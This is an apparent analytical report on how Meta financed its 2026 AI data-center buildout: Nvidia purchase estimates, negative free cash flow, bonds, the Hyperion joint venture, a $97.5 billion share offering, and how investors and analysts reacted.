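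The calculation also depends on how much Nvidia capacity Meta is adding. Meta's plans suggest about 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, but Meta rents some of this, and some runs on other chips. Its budget also limits how much Nvidia capacity it can buy. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $123 billion and leave little for unfinished sites such as Hyperion.

Two gigawatts of Nvidia capacity in Meta's own data centers seems more realistic. That would cost about $70 billion in total, half of Meta's capex, and up to $40 billion of it would go to Nvidia. If the capacity is 1.5-2.5 gigawatts and Nvidia receives $14-20 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would get $21-50 billion.

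The 2 gigawatts are the weak point, because outsiders can observe little of Meta's growth beyond Prometheus.

### Counting the GPUs

A second estimate starts from the number of racks Nvidia sells. In April, Nvidia's *What is the real cost of running AI at scale* (2026) said that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, were deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. The wording doesn't make clear whether that rate is for each company or for all of them combined.

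Nvidia's revenue suggests the latter. At $3.4 million each, 1,000 racks cost $3.4 billion. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers averaged $3.3 billion a week in the quarter to April 26, based on the revised figures in its July-quarter filing. Nvidia (2026) defined that category in its first-quarter results as public cloud companies and the largest consumer internet companies.

A thousand racks a week is about 3.7 million GPUs a year. Meta is one of five large buyers in the category, along with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. If Meta takes between a fifth and a quarter of those GPUs, it gets 750,000 to 940,000. Nvidia's sales to the group have since grown, reaching $60.1 billion in the October quarter according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The upper figure could therefore be about 1.2 million.

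At Bernstein's hardware price of about $47,000 per GPU, 750,000 to 1.2 million GPUs would cost $35-56 billion. Epoch AI gives a similar price, under $50,000 per GPU for a GB200 rack with networking. Meta may pay a little less. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis report that hyperscalers pay 5-10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do.

Blackwell prices are the right ones to use for most of 2026. Blackwell still made up the majority of Nvidia's system shipments in the July quarter, and Rubin production shipments began only the next quarter. In November, secwatch.observer listed five companies with Rubin racks shipping: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud business and Nebius. Meta wasn't on the list, which doesn't prove that it had received none, but its engineers had also described the Rubin racks for Prometheus as still on their way.

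### Why "millions" takes several years

Meta could not pay for even two million GPUs in 2026. The table shows what they would cost at different prices. The lower Rubin price comes from *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* (NewMaxx, 2026), which puts the cost of building Nvidia's latest system at $7.8 million. The per-GPU figures assume 72 GPUs per rack.

| What the price covers | Per rack | Per GPU | Two million GPUs |
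|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell computing hardware (Bernstein) | $3.4 million | $47,000 | $94 billion |
| Blackwell with physical infrastructure (Bernstein) | $5.9 million | $82,000 | $164 billion |
| Rubin system (NewMaxx) | $7.8 million | $108,000 | $217 billion |
| Rubin rack (Foxconn) | $9.1 million | $126,000 | $253 billion |

Two million GPUs of even the cheaper generation would cost more, including buildings and power, than the $145 billion at the top of Meta's guidance. They would also need more electricity than Meta seems to be adding in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment draws 2.1-2.3 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU, so two million would need at least 4.2 gigawatts. These limits fit Bloomberg's February report that Meta would deploy the chips "over the next few years".

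At these prices, the common valuation of the deal, "tens of billions of dollars", also looks low. One million Blackwell GPUs and one million Rubins would cost about $155 billion. Meta's own bill could be much smaller if many of the chips go to cloud companies that rent them to Meta.

### What Nvidia's sales suggest

Nvidia's revenue offers a check on both estimates. Its fiscal year 2027 runs from late January 2026 to the end of January 2027, close to Meta's calendar year. Data center sales were $271.9 billion in the first three quarters, including $107.6 billion in the October quarter. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a forecast of about $130 billion in total revenue for the fourth quarter. If data centers again make up 93% of revenue, their sales for the year will be about $393 billion.

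| Estimate of Meta's share | Applied to fiscal 2027 sales | Share of Meta's capex |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | $38 billion | 27% |
| 11% of data center revenue (Epoch AI, for 2024) | $43 billion | 31% |
| 13% of data center revenue (Epoch AI, for 2025) | $51 billion | 36% |

The three results agree partly because the estimates are related. Bloomberg's analysts had put Meta's share at 9.3% in January 2025, so the 9% reported a year later may not be new information. Epoch AI used the same estimate, among others, to reach 11%. It then raised the share to 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, the part of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom. That adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the share a weaker check on Meta's capex because Epoch AI used the capex to work it out.

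If the 13% figure is right, Meta spent about $25 billion on Nvidia equipment in 2025. Spending $45 billion in 2026, the middle of the estimated range, would be an increase of $20 billion, less than a third of the $68 billion growth in Meta's capex. That would contradict the rumor, reported by HotHardware in February, that most of the growth was going to Nvidia.

Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers are less helpful. Three unnamed direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. Meta is probably not one of them, because even 13% of Nvidia's revenue would be $23 billion, or 45% of Meta's capex for roughly the same six months.

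Nvidia's direct customers are the companies that buy from it, often server makers. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys GPUs, builds them into racks and sells the racks to Meta, the manufacturer is the direct customer and Meta is an indirect one. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end users in the United States and Europe.

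The route orders take to Nvidia can also change quickly. Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2027, while revenue from American customers fell slightly. Some of the increase may come from the same American buyers ordering through different companies. Nvidia estimates its indirect sales. TechSpot reported in 2025 that two indirect customers had each accounted for more than 10% of quarterly revenue, but Nvidia didn't name them either.

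The $35-55 billion leaves out GPUs that Meta rents from cloud companies, because rent is an expense rather than capital spending. When CoreWeave buys GPUs and rents them to Meta, Nvidia records a sale to CoreWeave, and Epoch AI counts the chips as CoreWeave's. Nvidia's total revenue from Meta's demand for computing power must therefore be higher. Nvidia's sales to AI cloud companies and other businesses outside the hyperscale group nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the October quarter, and Meta is a major customer of some of those companies.

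Timing makes a smaller difference. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to a server maker, which can be weeks or months before the finished racks are running in a data center. Meta counts the racks in its capex only when it pays for them.

### Which assumption matters most

The estimate depends most on how much Nvidia capacity is in Meta's own data centers. The base case assumes 2 gigawatts of Blackwell and $20 billion of hardware per gigawatt, all of it going to Nvidia, for a total of $40 billion. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

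| Assumption | Range tested | Nvidia's revenue from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia capacity Meta owns | 1.5-2.5 gigawatts | $30-50 billion |
| Nvidia's part of the hardware | GPUs only, or everything | $28-40 billion |
| Share of capacity that is Rubin | None to a quarter | $40-46 billion |
| Discount for a large buyer | 10% to none | $36-40 billion |

In 2027 the chip generation could matter as much as the capacity. Two gigawatts of Rubin racks would cost about $64 billion at Foxconn's price, $24 billion more than the Blackwell hardware. Nvidia's share of that is harder to estimate. NewMaxx puts the price of a Rubin GPU at about $50,000, so 72 of them would make up $3.6 million of a $7.8 million system. Memory makes up another quarter of the system's cost.

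### Did the deal raise Meta's forecast?

Meta's $115-135 billion forecast probably already included the purchases in the Nvidia deal. Meta published the forecast 20 days before the two companies announced the deal in February, but it would have been planning orders from its main chip supplier well before the announcement. Oninvest's *Nvidia will sell millions of chips to Meta* describes the deal as part of Meta's existing commitment to invest $600 billion in American data centers and related infrastructure by 2028.

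Meta didn't attribute any of its later increases to the deal either.

Nvidia may still have received part of April's $10 billion increase. Its systems contain a lot of memory, and NewMaxx's headline puts the rise in Nvidia's memory costs at 485%. If Nvidia passed some of that on, Meta would pay it more for the same machines. But Meta would have faced high memory prices even without the February agreement.

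The expanded partnership in October came too late to explain that month's revision, which Meta had published five days earlier.

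## Where does the money come from?

Advertising still pays for most of Meta's data centers, but in the third quarter of 2026 it no longer paid for all of them. Meta is covering the gap by borrowing, selling new shares, and bringing in partners who own some of the buildings.

### Free cash flow turns negative

Meta's free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to $784 million, according to Meta. In the third quarter of 2026 it was minus $2.12 billion, which Almazora describes as Meta's first shortfall in more than a decade.

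| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $30.0 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | -$2.1 billion |

Meta's business brought in about 9% more cash in the third quarter than a year earlier, while capex rose 80%. If capex had stayed at $19.4 billion, free cash flow would have grown to about $13.4 billion. The 9% increase was modest compared with the 26% rise in revenue because higher running costs, including rent for cloud capacity, used up most of the extra revenue.

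American tax law helps Meta pay for servers by delaying some of its taxes. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers from their taxable profit in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. At the 21% federal rate, a $100 server cuts that year's tax bill by up to $21. Meta pays more tax in later years, when it has nothing left to deduct for that server, but it can keep postponing the bill by buying more servers. Meta told investors in October 2025 to expect much lower federal tax payments.

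The third-quarter legal charge reduced profit far more than cash. Rijo reports that the agreement with state attorneys general could cost up to $18.59 billion, but Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of that in annual installments over 10 years, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. A separate case in New Mexico could be more urgent. On October 21, a judge there imposed a $25 billion civil penalty with 15% annual interest, or about $3.75 billion in interest a year. Meta plans to appeal and may have to post a bond or other collateral in the meantime.

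Free cash flow will probably be much worse in the fourth quarter. Meta's guidance implies capex of $49-59 billion for the quarter. Cash from operations was about $36 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, and if it grows by 9% again, free cash flow will be between minus $10 billion and minus $20 billion.

Meta can easily afford one such quarter. It held $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities on September 30, against $80.92 billion of long-term debt. But much of that cash is borrowed. Over the previous year, Meta's cash grew by $38 billion, from $44.45 billion, while its debt grew by $52 billion, from $28.83 billion.

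### Bonds

A bond is a loan that a company splits up and sells to many investors. The company pays a fixed rate of interest and repays the principal on a set date. Meta had no bonds until 2022. Most of its long-term debt now comes from two bond sales, each held the day after Meta told investors that spending would rise.

On October 30, 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in six parts, due between 2030 and 2065. On April 30, 2026, it sold roughly $25 billion more, due between 2031 and 2066. Its long-term debt rose by only about $22 billion in the first nine months of 2026, probably because $2.75 billion of older bonds are due in August 2027 and now count as short-term debt.

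In its second bond sale, in April 2026, Meta sold $4 billion of 40-year bonds at 6.45% interest, up from 5.75% on the 40-year bonds it sold in 2025. The increase adds $28 million a year in interest. Some of it may reflect higher interest rates for all borrowers, so the higher rate doesn't prove that investors had become more worried about Meta.

Meta can easily pay the interest. At an average rate of 5.5%, $81 billion of debt costs about $4.5 billion a year, compared with Meta's operating profit of $83.3 billion in 2025. The pace of borrowing matters more than the total, because Meta nearly tripled its long-term debt in a year and cannot keep doing so for long before lenders start to charge higher rates.

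### Who owns Hyperion?

Meta could have borrowed the money for its Louisiana campus in the same way. Instead, in October 2025, it set up a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, a firm that invests money for pension funds and other clients. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into the venture, which owns the campus.
2. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture and contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion back.
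3. A holding company on Blue Owl's side, Beignet Investor, sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for its part of the project. The bond manager PIMCO bought most of them. Meta is not the borrower.
4. Meta manages the construction and will run the site.
5. From 2029, Meta will rent the buildings. The first leases last only four years, with options to extend, and the rent will pay the bondholders.
6. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

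The last step is a residual value guarantee. If the agreed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $14 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe the venture $6 billion. Lenders need this protection because few other companies could use a site this large, and they would otherwise have to trust Meta to renew its leases until 2049, when the bonds fall due.

The buildings and the $27 billion of bonds stay off Meta's balance sheet. Including the bonds would raise its long-term debt from $81 billion to about $108 billion. When the leases begin, Meta will record a debt for the rent, but only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, so a four-year lease adds much less debt than a 20-year lease on the same building. Meta would record the guarantee as a debt only if it expected to have to pay.

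Critics of such ventures argue that this is Meta's debt under another name, and economically they are largely right. The rating agency S&P graded the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. An unfinished data center in rural Louisiana would not earn that grade without Meta's promises behind it. The guarantee would also cost Meta the most if demand for AI collapsed, because Meta would want to leave just as the campus lost its value.

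The cap limits Meta's loss and Meta can leave after four years, but it pays for that flexibility. The venture's bonds carry 6.58% interest, while Meta's own 20-year bonds from the same month pay 5.5%. On $27 billion, the difference is nearly $300 million a year, which Meta will presumably pay through its rent.

The original venture cannot cover all of Hyperion's current budget of more than $50 billion. Meta plans to finance its El Paso campus through a similar partnership with BlackRock, according to *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

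### The October share sale

On October 26, 2026, Meta announced that it would raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. This was its first issue of new stock since 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). Unlike a bond, a share never has to be repaid, but each new one leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

Meta first planned to sell $22.5 billion of Class A shares (the ordinary shares that already trade on the stock exchange), $12.5 billion of preferred stock and up to $60 billion of new Class C shares. By the time it set the final price later that day, it had increased the Class A portion to $25 billion, bringing the total to $97.5 billion (Meta, 2026).

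| Part | Amount | What investors get | When Meta gets the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares, through a forward sale | $25 billion | Ordinary shares, with votes | By November 19, 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | Dividends, then ordinary shares in August 2029 | When the sale closes, days after pricing |
| Class C shares, sold on the market | Up to $60 billion | Shares without votes | Gradually, from early 2027 at the earliest |

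The only money Meta could expect in 2026 was the $12.5 billion from the preferred stock. Headlines about a $95 billion share sale were accurate about the plan, but readers could easily think Meta was about to receive the whole sum.

#### The forward sale

In a forward sale, a company fixes the price of its new shares now and issues them later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) describes Meta's forward sale. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs arrange to supply 40 million shares, which they may borrow from existing owners. Investors buy these shares at $625 each, but Meta receives nothing yet. On one or more dates up to November 19, 2027, Meta issues 40 million new shares to the banks and receives about $24.9 billion, or $622.50 a share. The banks can use the new shares to replace any they borrowed.

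The forward sale suits a company that has $82 billion in cash but expects to need more. Shareholders' stakes aren't diluted until Meta takes the money, and Meta is protected if its share price falls. At $500 a share, selling 40 million new shares would raise only $20 billion, $4.9 billion less than the forward sale. But at $750 a share, Meta would have raised $5.1 billion more by waiting.

Investors ordered about five times as many shares as Meta was selling in its $25 billion stock offering, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026). That implies orders of roughly $125 billion. More than half of the shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders, and the 15 largest buyers took about 70%. Meta still had to price the shares 2.7% below the previous Friday's close, a discount worth about $700 million. It expected the sale to close on October 29.

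#### The preferred stock

Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays dividends for a few years and then automatically turns into ordinary shares. Meta offered this stock as 250 million depositary shares, each representing one-twentieth of a preferred share. The offering totals $12.5 billion, or $50 per depositary share and $1,000 per preferred share. Deutscher gives the conversion date as August 15, 2029.

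The number of ordinary shares an investor receives usually depends on the share price at conversion. In the table's hypothetical example, the number varies only when the price is between $625 and $750.

| Meta's share price in August 2029 | Ordinary shares for each $1,000 invested | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.60 | $800 |
| $700 | 1.43 | $1,000 |
| $900 | 1.33 | $1,200 |

The investor bears the whole loss if Meta's share price falls and misses the first part of any gain, and the dividends compensate for this. Meta gets cash immediately, delivers fewer shares if its share price rises, and never has to repay the $1,000. Meta said the money was for "general corporate purposes", so it isn't reserved for data centers.

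The final total may be slightly higher than $97.5 billion. Meta expected to give the banks 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million more depositary shares, worth about $1.9 billion. Deutscher also mentions an option on 3.375 billion more common shares, but that must mean $3.375 billion worth, since Meta has only about 2.5 billion shares.

#### The Class C shares

Class C shares don't exist yet. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, the company's new charter takes effect on January 19, 2027. Shareholders will then receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. Like a two-for-one stock split, this doubles the number of shares without raising money or changing the company's value.

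The money would come from selling Class C shares in an at-the-market program, in which a company sells small amounts on the stock exchange at the going price over months or years. Meta could sell more when the share price is high and stop when the price is low or the company doesn't need the cash. EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) reports that Meta had not agreed on any terms for these sales, so it may sell up to $60 billion in shares, or none.

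Meta has told investors that non-voting shares help preserve Zuckerberg's control, but raising the $60 billion with voting shares would, by itself, barely weaken that control. Companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife's organization hold 315.8 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and give them 56.1% of the votes. Selling $60 billion of Class A shares at $625 each would add 96 million votes and reduce that percentage to about 55.2%.

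Almazora reports that an agreement with the board lets Zuckerberg immediately sell 20% of the new Class C shares he receives. The proceeds would go to him, not Meta, and he could use them to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires without giving up any votes.

#### Is $97.5 billion a lot?

At $625 a share, Meta is worth about $1.6 trillion, so selling the full amount would reduce existing shareholders' stake by roughly 6%, which is noticeable but not drastic. Other large technology companies have also sold equity, including Alphabet, which raised $84.75 billion in June 2026.

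The amount is close to what Meta may need in a single year. At its third-quarter pace, Meta's operations bring in about $131 billion a year. If capex in 2027 stayed at the pace implied for the fourth quarter of 2026, $197-237 billion a year, it would exceed that by $66-106 billion. Faster advertising growth would narrow the gap. But if the gap is close to that size, Meta will need to raise more for 2028 or spend less.

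### Is Nvidia funding its own customer?

Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (2026). Critics often object that such deals in the AI industry can make a supplier's sales look stronger than the real demand, because the customer may spend the supplier's money on the supplier's own products. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips.

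The objection is weak in Meta's case because the sum is so small. Nvidia probably receives $35-55 billion from Meta's 2026 capex. Even if Meta spent the whole $3 billion on Nvidia chips, it would cover only 5-9% of that year's purchases, or about a month of them. The $3 billion is also only 12% of the Class A sale and 2% of Meta's capex.

Meta also didn't need Nvidia as a buyer. Investors ordered about five times as many shares as were available, so others would have taken Nvidia's portion. If Nvidia bought in the Class A sale, its $3 billion went first to the banks, and Meta may not receive the cash until November 2027, so that money can hardly have paid for chips in 2026.

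Nvidia gets shares for its money, so its investment isn't a hidden discount on chips as long as it paid the same price per share as other investors. AMD's warrant is a clearer example of a supplier rewarding Meta for its orders.

The objection applies better to the companies that rent chips to Meta. Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and Nebius, which are much smaller than Meta and borrow heavily to buy Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's support may well lead them to buy GPUs they otherwise wouldn't. But Meta's rent brings in money from outside that circle, since advertisers ultimately pay most of it.

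MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported that the three chipmakers had "expressed interest" in the share sale, and Almazora put their combined amount at up to $5 billion. An expression of interest is not binding, so the chipmakers can decide not to buy, and the banks can sell them fewer shares or none.

Nvidia went further in its own announcement that day, promising that it "will invest" $3 billion. AMD and Broadcom had still only expressed interest, and if the $5 billion limit still applied, at most $2 billion was left for them. A total of $5 billion would not change the argument much, because it is less than 4% of Meta's 2026 capex and would come from three competing suppliers.

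### What Meta has already promised to pay

Meta has committed to spend about $825 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). Most of that falls under two categories in Meta's October filing.

| Commitment | Amount | What it covers | When Meta pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable contracts | $454.5 billion | Mostly cloud capacity, servers, networks, data centers and consumer devices | $121.4 billion in 2027, most of the rest later |
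| Leases that haven't begun | $355.7 billion | Mainly data centers | Over many years, with some leases starting as late as 2036 |
| Not itemized by Reuters | About $15 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

At the end of March, the same two categories came to $420.6 billion, nearly double the total six months earlier. In March, Meta described leases with terms of up to 30 years. A long lease makes the total look alarming because it adds decades of rent at once. If Meta paid the $355.7 billion evenly over 15 years, for example, the rent would be about $24 billion a year.

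The contracts are more pressing because the $121.4 billion due in 2027 exceeds the $115.8 billion that Meta's operations brought in during 2025. This comparison overstates the problem, since Meta subtracts cloud rent before it calculates cash from operations, and part of the $121.4 billion would therefore already be deducted from that year's figure. Adding the full $825 billion to forecasts of Meta's capex and expenses would count a lot of money twice.

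Even so, the commitments reduce Meta's freedom to cut back. Zuckerberg argued in 2025 that Meta could slow construction if it built too much. It can still slow work on data centers it hasn't ordered, but it would owe the money for any it has already ordered. Shareholders bear this risk more than lenders, because Meta has to pay its contracts and debts before paying dividends.

### Job cuts and Reality Labs

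In April 2026, Meta told staff that job cuts would help offset its investments, and in May it laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. If each job cost $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and shares, the company would save $4 billion a year, before counting the $1.18 billion of severance. That is about 6% of the increase in capex between 2025 and 2026, or enough to pay for 10 days of capex. Part of the saving would come from giving employees fewer shares, which doesn't free up any cash.

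Meta also cut about 1,500 jobs in January 2026 at Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. It had decided to move some of the division's budget away from the metaverse, virtual worlds where people meet as avatars. Meta planned to spend the savings on glasses and other wearable devices, many of which use AI, rather than on data centers.

Closing Reality Labs, which lost $19.2 billion in 2025, would save far more than the layoffs but would still cover only 28% of the $68 billion increase in capex.

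## How did investors and analysts react?

Investors sold Meta's shares after four of the five quarterly reports it published between October 2025 and October 2026. The exception was January 2026, when Meta announced its first range for 2026 capital spending and a strong sales forecast. The shares closed at $751.67 on October 29, 2025. On November 30, 2026, Meta's chief operating officer filed to sell some of his shares at an average of $630.99, according to InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026). That price was 16% lower than the close thirteen months earlier, although Meta's quarterly revenue grew by about 25% in the past year.

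### The share price after each event

Meta publishes its results just after the New York stock market closes at 4 p.m. Some electronic trading continues into the evening, so the after-hours price shows investors' first reaction. But far fewer people trade then, and the earliest trades happen before executives have answered questions. The next day's closing price reflects many more investors' opinions.

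| Event | Outside market hours | At the next close |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025: results, warning of higher spending in 2026 | Down 7.7% | Down about 11% |
| January 28, 2026: results, first 2026 capex range | – | Up about 10% |
| February 17: Nvidia agreement | Up | – |
| April 29: results, capex range raised | Down more than 6% | Down, the most in six months |
| July 29: results, bottom of range raised | Down as much as 10%, later 7% | Down, probably 8% or more |
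| October 21: results, bottom of range raised again | Up more than 5% | Down 7% |
| October 26: share sale announced before the market opened | Up 1.6% | Down 1.9% |
| November 5: fall in AI stocks | – | Down 2-4% |

Meta's shares reversed early gains twice in October 2026. Gerut reported that they rose more than 5% on the evening of October 21, but by the next day's close Meta had lost 7% of its market value, or $124 billion, according to Ingham's *Meta loses $124bn in value* (2026). Five days later, TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026) reported a small rise before the market opened, and MarketWatch reported a small fall by the end of the day.

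The closing figure for July is inferred from Reuters' *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites* (2026), which described an 8% drop during trading on October 22 as Meta's largest since July. The July drop was therefore probably at least that big, and it almost certainly came on July 30, the day after the results.

The clearest reaction to the Nvidia announcement was a drop of about 4% in AMD's shares, while Nvidia's and Meta's rose. Investors presumably thought AMD had lost an order. A week later, AMD announced its own agreement with Meta.

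### Why a larger budget got a better reception

Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025 after it warned about its 2026 capital spending without giving a figure. When it gave a very large figure in January, the shares rose 10%. The difference was mostly due to the sales and profit forecasts.

| | October 29, 2025 | January 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the quarter | $51.2 billion (analysts expected $49.5 billion) | $59.9 billion (analysts expected $58.4 billion) |
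| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $56-59 billion (analysts expected $57.4 billion) | $53.5-56.5 billion (analysts expected about $51.4 billion) |
| Capex in 2026 | "Notably larger" growth than in 2025 | $115-135 billion |
| Profit in 2026 | No forecast, but much faster growth in costs | Operating profit above the 2025 level |

Reported sales beat expectations both times. But the midpoint of the October revenue forecast was $57.5 billion, almost exactly what analysts expected, so investors learned that costs would grow faster without getting a new reason to expect faster sales growth. Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) attributed the fall in Meta's shares to concern that the investments wouldn't pay off.

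In January, the $55 billion midpoint of Meta's first-quarter revenue forecast was about 7% above expectations. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) also reports fourth-quarter earnings of $8.88 a share, against an expected $8.19. Meta's promise of a higher operating profit in 2026 mattered too, because it limited how much the spending could hurt profit that year.

The January capex range was well above what analysts had expected. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported that analysts were forecasting $97 billion of expenses for 2026. That figure was almost certainly a capex forecast, because Meta's total expenses were already about $118 billion in 2025. The midpoint of the January range was $28 billion above the forecast.

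The shares could rise despite the higher spending because, on a rough calculation, the improved sales outlook outweighed the added costs. Spread over 5.5 years, an extra $28 billion of servers adds about $5 billion a year to depreciation. The revenue forecast beat expectations by $3.6 billion for one quarter, or more than $14 billion a year if the improvement lasted. The calculation is rough because some of that revenue would go on running costs, and analysts had probably raised their capex forecasts since October.

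### Subtracting the market's move

Shares often fall because the whole market is falling. To estimate how much of a price move is specific to one company, investors subtract the change in a market index from the change in the company's share price.

On October 22, 2026, Meta's stock fell 7%, a loss of $124 billion in market value, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 2.6%. If Meta had fallen only as much as the index, it would have lost about $46 billion, which leaves about $78 billion attributable to Meta's own news.

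How much of the fall was specific to Meta depends on the index used for comparison and on how strongly Meta's shares usually respond to the market. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, closed down 2.9% that day, according to *Wall Street Schluss* (2026). Using that index reduces the difference to 4.1 percentage points. If Meta's shares typically move 1.2% for every 1% move in the Nasdaq Composite, the market accounts for 3.1 percentage points of the fall and factors specific to Meta account for 3.9.

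All these results may be too low, because Meta's report helped cause the market's fall. The German headline of *Wall Street Schluss* attributes the drop in AI stocks to a "Meta shock." If Meta's spending and need for cash made investors doubt the whole industry, subtracting the index's fall also removes part of the effect of Meta's news. A reasonable range for that effect is therefore 4-7%.

### Too much news at once

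Even that 4-7% can't be the effect of higher capex alone. Meta's new range was hardly a surprise, since its midpoint matched Visible Alpha's average forecast of about $140 billion. Investors had plenty of other news to react to:

- Free cash flow turned negative.
- Meta announced the new Class C shares and, according to Ingham, a need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the coming years.
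- Its spending commitments had grown to about $825 billion, from nearly $700 billion in July.
- The $25 billion New Mexico penalty came hours before the results.
- The board's share agreement with Zuckerberg became public.

Revenue was better than expected. Reuters also mentions a 10% fall in the shares of Lam Research, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, and reported remarks by Nvidia's chief executive about smaller AI companies struggling to find financing.

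It isn't clear whether Meta's profit was good or bad news. It earned $3.83 a share, or $7.40 without the charge for the settlement with state attorneys general. Analysts had expected about $5.70, according to *Meta's Capital Raise Is Spooking Investors* (Jadeja, 2026), probably because only some of them had included the settlement, which was announced in August. A similar problem arose in October 2025, when a tax charge cut earnings to $1.05 a share. Analysts had expected $6.72, and Meta would have earned $7.25 without the charge.

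Reporters gave different reasons for the July fall. Paul and Singh, in *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending*, linked it to a 91% drop in free cash flow. Roytburg (2026) blamed higher costs, which had led to disappointing earnings. Sharma and Kyal (2026), in *Meta postQ*, put second-quarter expenses at $42 billion, which was 8.4%, or about $3.3 billion, above analysts' forecasts. The legal charges and severance pay that Meta reported in July total about $3.6 billion, slightly more than that difference. If analysts excluded both, their forecasts for Meta's other costs were quite accurate.

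The fall in Meta's shares in April is the best evidence that spending itself can move the price. Visible Alpha (2026) wrote that investors paid more attention to the size of the capex increase than to better-than-expected earnings. Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026) reported that the new capex range exceeded analysts' estimates. The midpoint of the range was $135 billion, roughly $9 billion above the analysts' average at the time of about $126 billion.

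The loss in market value was much larger than $9 billion. Even at its lowest share price of the past year, $519, Meta was worth about $1.3 trillion, and 6% of that is $78 billion. Investors can't have been reacting only to one year's extra spending. They probably also came to expect higher spending in later years or lower earnings from the investment.

### Most analysts stayed positive

Analysts were calmer than shareholders from the start. In October 2025, Debra Aho Williamson of the research firm Sonata Insights told the Associated Press that the focus on capital spending was "completely warranted" but that 26% revenue growth showed AI was improving Meta's ads. The outlook for advertising also reassured Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* (2025) kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $850. Morningstar understood why investors were nervous after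 Meta's losses on Reality Labs, but considered them too pessimistic.

Thirteen months later, the shares were about $220 below Morningstar's fair value estimate, so the price has not yet matched that optimism. This doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, because a fair value estimate doesn't come with a date by which the price should reach it.

Some analysts became more optimistic even as the price fell. Jadeja reports that the investment bank Piper Sandler raised its price target, the level it expects the shares to reach within about a year, from $785 to $875. The new target is 39% above the price at the end of November. Jadeja's publication, 24/7 Wall St., had a target of $784 and rated the shares a "buy". Such targets are weak evidence, because analysts at banks and brokerages recommend buying far more often than selling.

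The better argument for Meta's shares is that they had become cheap relative to expected profit. In late October, investors paid $19 for each dollar of profit that analysts expected Meta to earn over the next year, compared with $23 for Alphabet and $25 for Microsoft. The gap could mean that Meta was a bargain, or that investors trusted the forecasts for Meta less.

Analysts lowered their forecasts of Meta's profit after the July results. They raised their average estimate of 2026 revenue by 0.3%, or about $0.8 billion, Sharma and Kyal report, but they raised their estimate of expenses by 2.5%, or roughly $4 billion. Their forecast of capital spending rose 1.9%.

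TheStreet Pro cut its Meta rating from 1 to 3 on its scale after the same results, citing spending and free cash flow. *New Meta Rating as Spending Weighs on Expectations* (2026) argued that Wall Street had not done "the necessary math" when setting 2026 profit forecasts.

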